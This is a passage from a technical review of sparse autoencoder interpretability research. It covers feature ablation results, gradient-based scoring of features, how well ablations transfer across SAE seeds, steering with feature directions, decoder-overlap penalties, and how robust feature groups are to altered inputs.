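For each task, they selected features that fired at the last token of the prompt on at least 90% of examples and did so consistently across different prompt templates. They then set all these features to zero at that token, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged, including the part the SAE does not reconstruct. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size whose features fired about as often and as strongly. The table gives the number of selected features, the accuracy after ablating them and, in brackets, the average accuracy after ablating a random set. Before the ablation, the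 model had answered every test example correctly.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5: 95.7% (98.3%) | 5: 65.1% (95.7%) | 4: 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labels | 25: 76.5% (93.4%) | 9: 18.4% (93.6%) | 14: 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rules | 78: 71.3% (94.4%) | 22: 47.1% (95.7%) | 20: 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 27: 89.9% (98.7%) | 14: 72.9% (98.2%) | 16: 66.0% (97.5%) |

Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing random ones in all twelve cases, with drops of 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Removing nine of the 65,536 features made the model fail on most of the label examples, so these small sets contribute to the tasks.

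Hoang and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy after ablating a set of features does not mean every feature in the set is necessary. They did not report accuracy after ablating the features one at a time, so one or two features could account for most of the drop. The experiment shows that the sets matter, but not whether their members are redundant.

The selection rule also excludes shards and tiles, because it requires each feature to fire on 90% of examples and they fire in separate contexts. In the ReLU SAE, even large sets had small effects, and removing 78 features reduced accuracy on the rules task by only 28.7 points. The remaining features may have supplied the same information, or the selected features may have contributed less. An experimenter could test this by removing more features until the behaviour disappears.

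For factual knowledge, the sets were far larger. Hoang and colleagues used an existing method that looks for the smallest set of features an experimenter can copy from one prompt to another to change a single fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the city's language or continent. The method selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, 2,828 from the TopK SAE and 3,654 from the Matryoshka SAE. Each set has to work for many cities, and many of its features fired in fewer than eight of the contexts tested, so these counts are not the number of features that carry any one city's country.

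### Good detectors can be poor targets

A feature that predicts a behaviour well can be the wrong one to change. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) illustrates this with a network that holds the same number $X$ in two places but uses only the second. Because the two copies are identical, a probe on the first predicts the output perfectly, and its weight implies that raising that copy by 1 would raise the output by 1. But changing the first copy has no effect.

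They propose ranking features by the expected effect of a planned change instead:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the activations, $\Delta(H)$ is the change to them, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient of the output, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. For ablation, $\Delta$ removes the feature's contribution. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt.

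Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as naming a country's capital. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It read only the last token, so it predicted no change for any feature that fired only earlier in the prompt. Redundancy therefore explains at most part of the difference between the gradient and the probe.

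In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues selected the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates how a feature's rank can differ from its effect when ablated but adds no independent evidence.

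The gradient can also miss a redundant group. In the three-feature example with a threshold of 0.8, a small change to any one feature does not change the behaviour, so the gradient is zero for all three. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes small changes and may not hold for larger ones. They also ablated sets of up to ten features. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe weight, but they did not compare ablating a set with ablating its members individually.

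### Whether an ablation carries over to another dictionary

If a feature's effect comes from the network and not from a particular training run, a matching feature in a retrained SAE should have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and paired 128 features from each SAE with their closest one-to-one matches in the other four, judged by decoder direction. Li then ablated the two features of each pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$:

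$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. The table shows how many of the 2,560 pairs in each setting passed. In the last column, a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features replaces the single match. The combination is fitted to reproduce what the first feature adds at its layer.

| Setting | Active features per image patch | Best match | Weighted combination |
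|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 552 | 304 (12%) | 345 (13%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,104 (43%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 1,852 (72%) |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches, so the passing pairs are good evidence of effects that do not depend on the seed. The share of pairs that passed fell as the number of active features rose, but the settings also differ in model, layer and dictionary size, which may explain the drop instead.

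The same comparison at the layer where the SAE operates gives an error of

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' activations, and $r$ is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first's. Using this error to predict whether a pair would pass gave the wrong answer for at most 1.3% of pairs. If $c$ is 0.7, the error cannot fall below 0.51, however well the activations agree. A decoder cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold for saying that a feature recurs, is therefore too low to show that two features are interchangeable.

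Combining features helped with only a few more pairs in each setting, but this doesn't show that dictionaries seldom divide a variable differently, because a combination can correct only one kind of difference. Adding two features together restores a feature that the second SAE has split in half. But if the first SAE has a narrow feature that covers half the activity of a broad one in the second, no weight on the broad feature makes it fire only where the narrow one does. The best scaled copy leaves an error of 0.5, which is too large to pass unless other features can cancel the excess.

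### Steering with one member of a group

Steering adds a feature's decoder direction to the activations. *Many Are My Names* argues that this avoids the problem with ablation, which removes only one of several features carrying the same signal. Because steering adds a signal instead, using one feature's direction should produce the behaviour even if other features also represent it.

Shards have nearly the same decoder direction, so steering with any one of them strengthens the variable that they all write, much as the directions for "the" and for possessives had similar effects in the injection test. For the same reason, an analyst cannot learn from steering how much of the variable a feature normally supplies. Steering with a feature that fires on 1% of the relevant inputs could have the same effect as steering with one that fires on all of them.

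The persona study steered Gemma-3-4B-IT at every token, adding or subtracting twice the feature's highest recorded activation. A feature passed if a language-model judge found a consistent effect on at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two of six groups. As a control, the researchers steered with 50 random directions of similar strength at each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% also passed. A consistent change in the output is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular role.

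The kind of change a feature or direction causes is better evidence. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across most of the groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the selected features. Fifteen of the selected features made the model bring in its usual assistant identity or habits, while none of the random directions did. Such features are rare, so even if the 86 random directions that passed had produced these effects as often as the selected features, there would have been about a 3% chance of seeing none.

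Two features made the model write as an immersed character when the researchers added them, and as a detached assistant when they subtracted them. The detachment was strongest when they subtracted both together, so steering a group can have a stronger effect than steering one member, although the researchers did not measure the difference.

Bhalla and colleagues object to steering with single features because, if a feature covers only part of a curved variable, pushing along its direction moves the activations off the curve that the network uses. For example, if the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, starting at Monday and pushing in the direction of Thursday, 154 degrees away, moves the activations off the circle.

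| Strength of the push | Angle from Monday | Nearest days | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77° | Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.45 |
| 2 | 133° | Wednesday and Thursday | 1.18 |
| 5 | 148° | Thursday | 4.12 |

A weak push ends between the wrong days and well inside the circle, and a push strong enough to point almost toward Thursday ends far outside it. To land on Thursday, an experimenter has to remove Monday's contribution as well as add Thursday's. The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to, because one feature is enough when the members of a group share a direction, while tiles require changing several activations together.

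The same intervention on a feature can have different effects in different contexts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits by their average pairwise cosine, which is 1 if every change points in the same direction. Few features scored close to 1. Features involved in copying and similar tasks mostly had scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy differs from prompt to prompt. Features for facts had more regular effects, but these usually spanned several directions.

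Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, also found steering fragile. They reproduced basic cases of Anthropic's well-known demonstrations using public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. Features on similar themes were also hard to tell apart. As a working standard, they require a feature to fire reliably on instances of a concept and to change the concept's role in the output when manipulated. A member of a distributed group, such as one of the four coffee features in the earlier table, can fail the first requirement even if the group as a whole meets both.

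### Making features nearly perpendicular

If overlapping decoder directions cause side effects, training could reduce the overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a limit on how far the output after an intervention can differ from the intended one. When the intervention changes feature $j$ by $\delta$, the part of the limit that depends on the intervention is proportional to

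$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (d_k \cdot d_j)^2$$

A neighbouring feature with a decoder cosine of 0.9 adds $0.81\,\delta^2$ to this, and one with a cosine of 0.2 adds only $0.04\,\delta^2$.

The sum cannot reach zero in a large dictionary. For $m$ features in $n$ dimensions, a standard geometric bound implies that it averages at least $m/n - 1$. The SAEs in the study have 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the average is at least 27. Most of that comes from thousands of tiny overlaps. The derivation assumes that the model reads every feature with a dot product, but a TopK encoder keeps only the strongest features and so ignores most small overlaps. In practice, the penalty may help mainly by removing the few large overlaps.

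Miller and colleagues trained four TopK SAEs, each with 20 active features and a different strength of penalty on decoder overlap. They inserted each SAE into the middle of the model and adapted the model to it. Accuracy on school mathematics problems did not differ significantly between the four. To test interventions, they replaced the feature for a first name with another feature and checked whether the model used the new name and still solved the problem. In one case, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the correct answer of 624. They report that a stronger penalty made such interventions more isolated.

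This result comes from a network that had been changed to fit the SAE. All information had to pass through the 20 active features, so no copy of a name could remain in the part of the activations that an SAE normally fails to reconstruct. In an unmodified network, intervening on the SAE's features might leave such a copy in place. Perpendicular directions also do not guarantee that each feature represents one variable, as the synthetic tests with too few features showed.

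### Changed and adversarial inputs

None of these studies tests whether a group's summed activity is more robust to altered inputs than its best member's activity. Hoang and colleagues cite work in which tiny adversarial changes to the input altered the concepts an SAE represented, but that work does not compare one feature with several.

When the members fire together, geometry gives some reason to expect a group's reading to be harder to manipulate than a single feature's. In the earlier example, ten features have encoders with pairwise cosines of 0.2, and each reads half of the variable. To reduce one feature's reading from 0.5 to zero, an attacker has to shift the activation vector by at least 0.5. Reducing the average of all ten to zero takes a shift of 0.94, nearly twice as large. A reading along the variable's direction takes a shift of 1, so the group is still slightly easier to manipulate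 than a good probe.

This advantage disappears when only one member is active at a time, because the attacker only has to suppress that one. A larger group also gives more opportunities for false alarms. If each of ten features fires wrongly on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, at least one fires wrongly on 9.6% of inputs.

To test how robust a feature group's summed activation is, a researcher could choose the group on one set of texts, then compare the sum with the group's best single feature and a direct probe on altered texts. The thresholds for all three would initially be set to give the same false-alarm rate. The researcher would also need to design a separate attack for each method, because an attack aimed at a single feature might leave the rest of the group unaffected and make the sum look more robust than it is.
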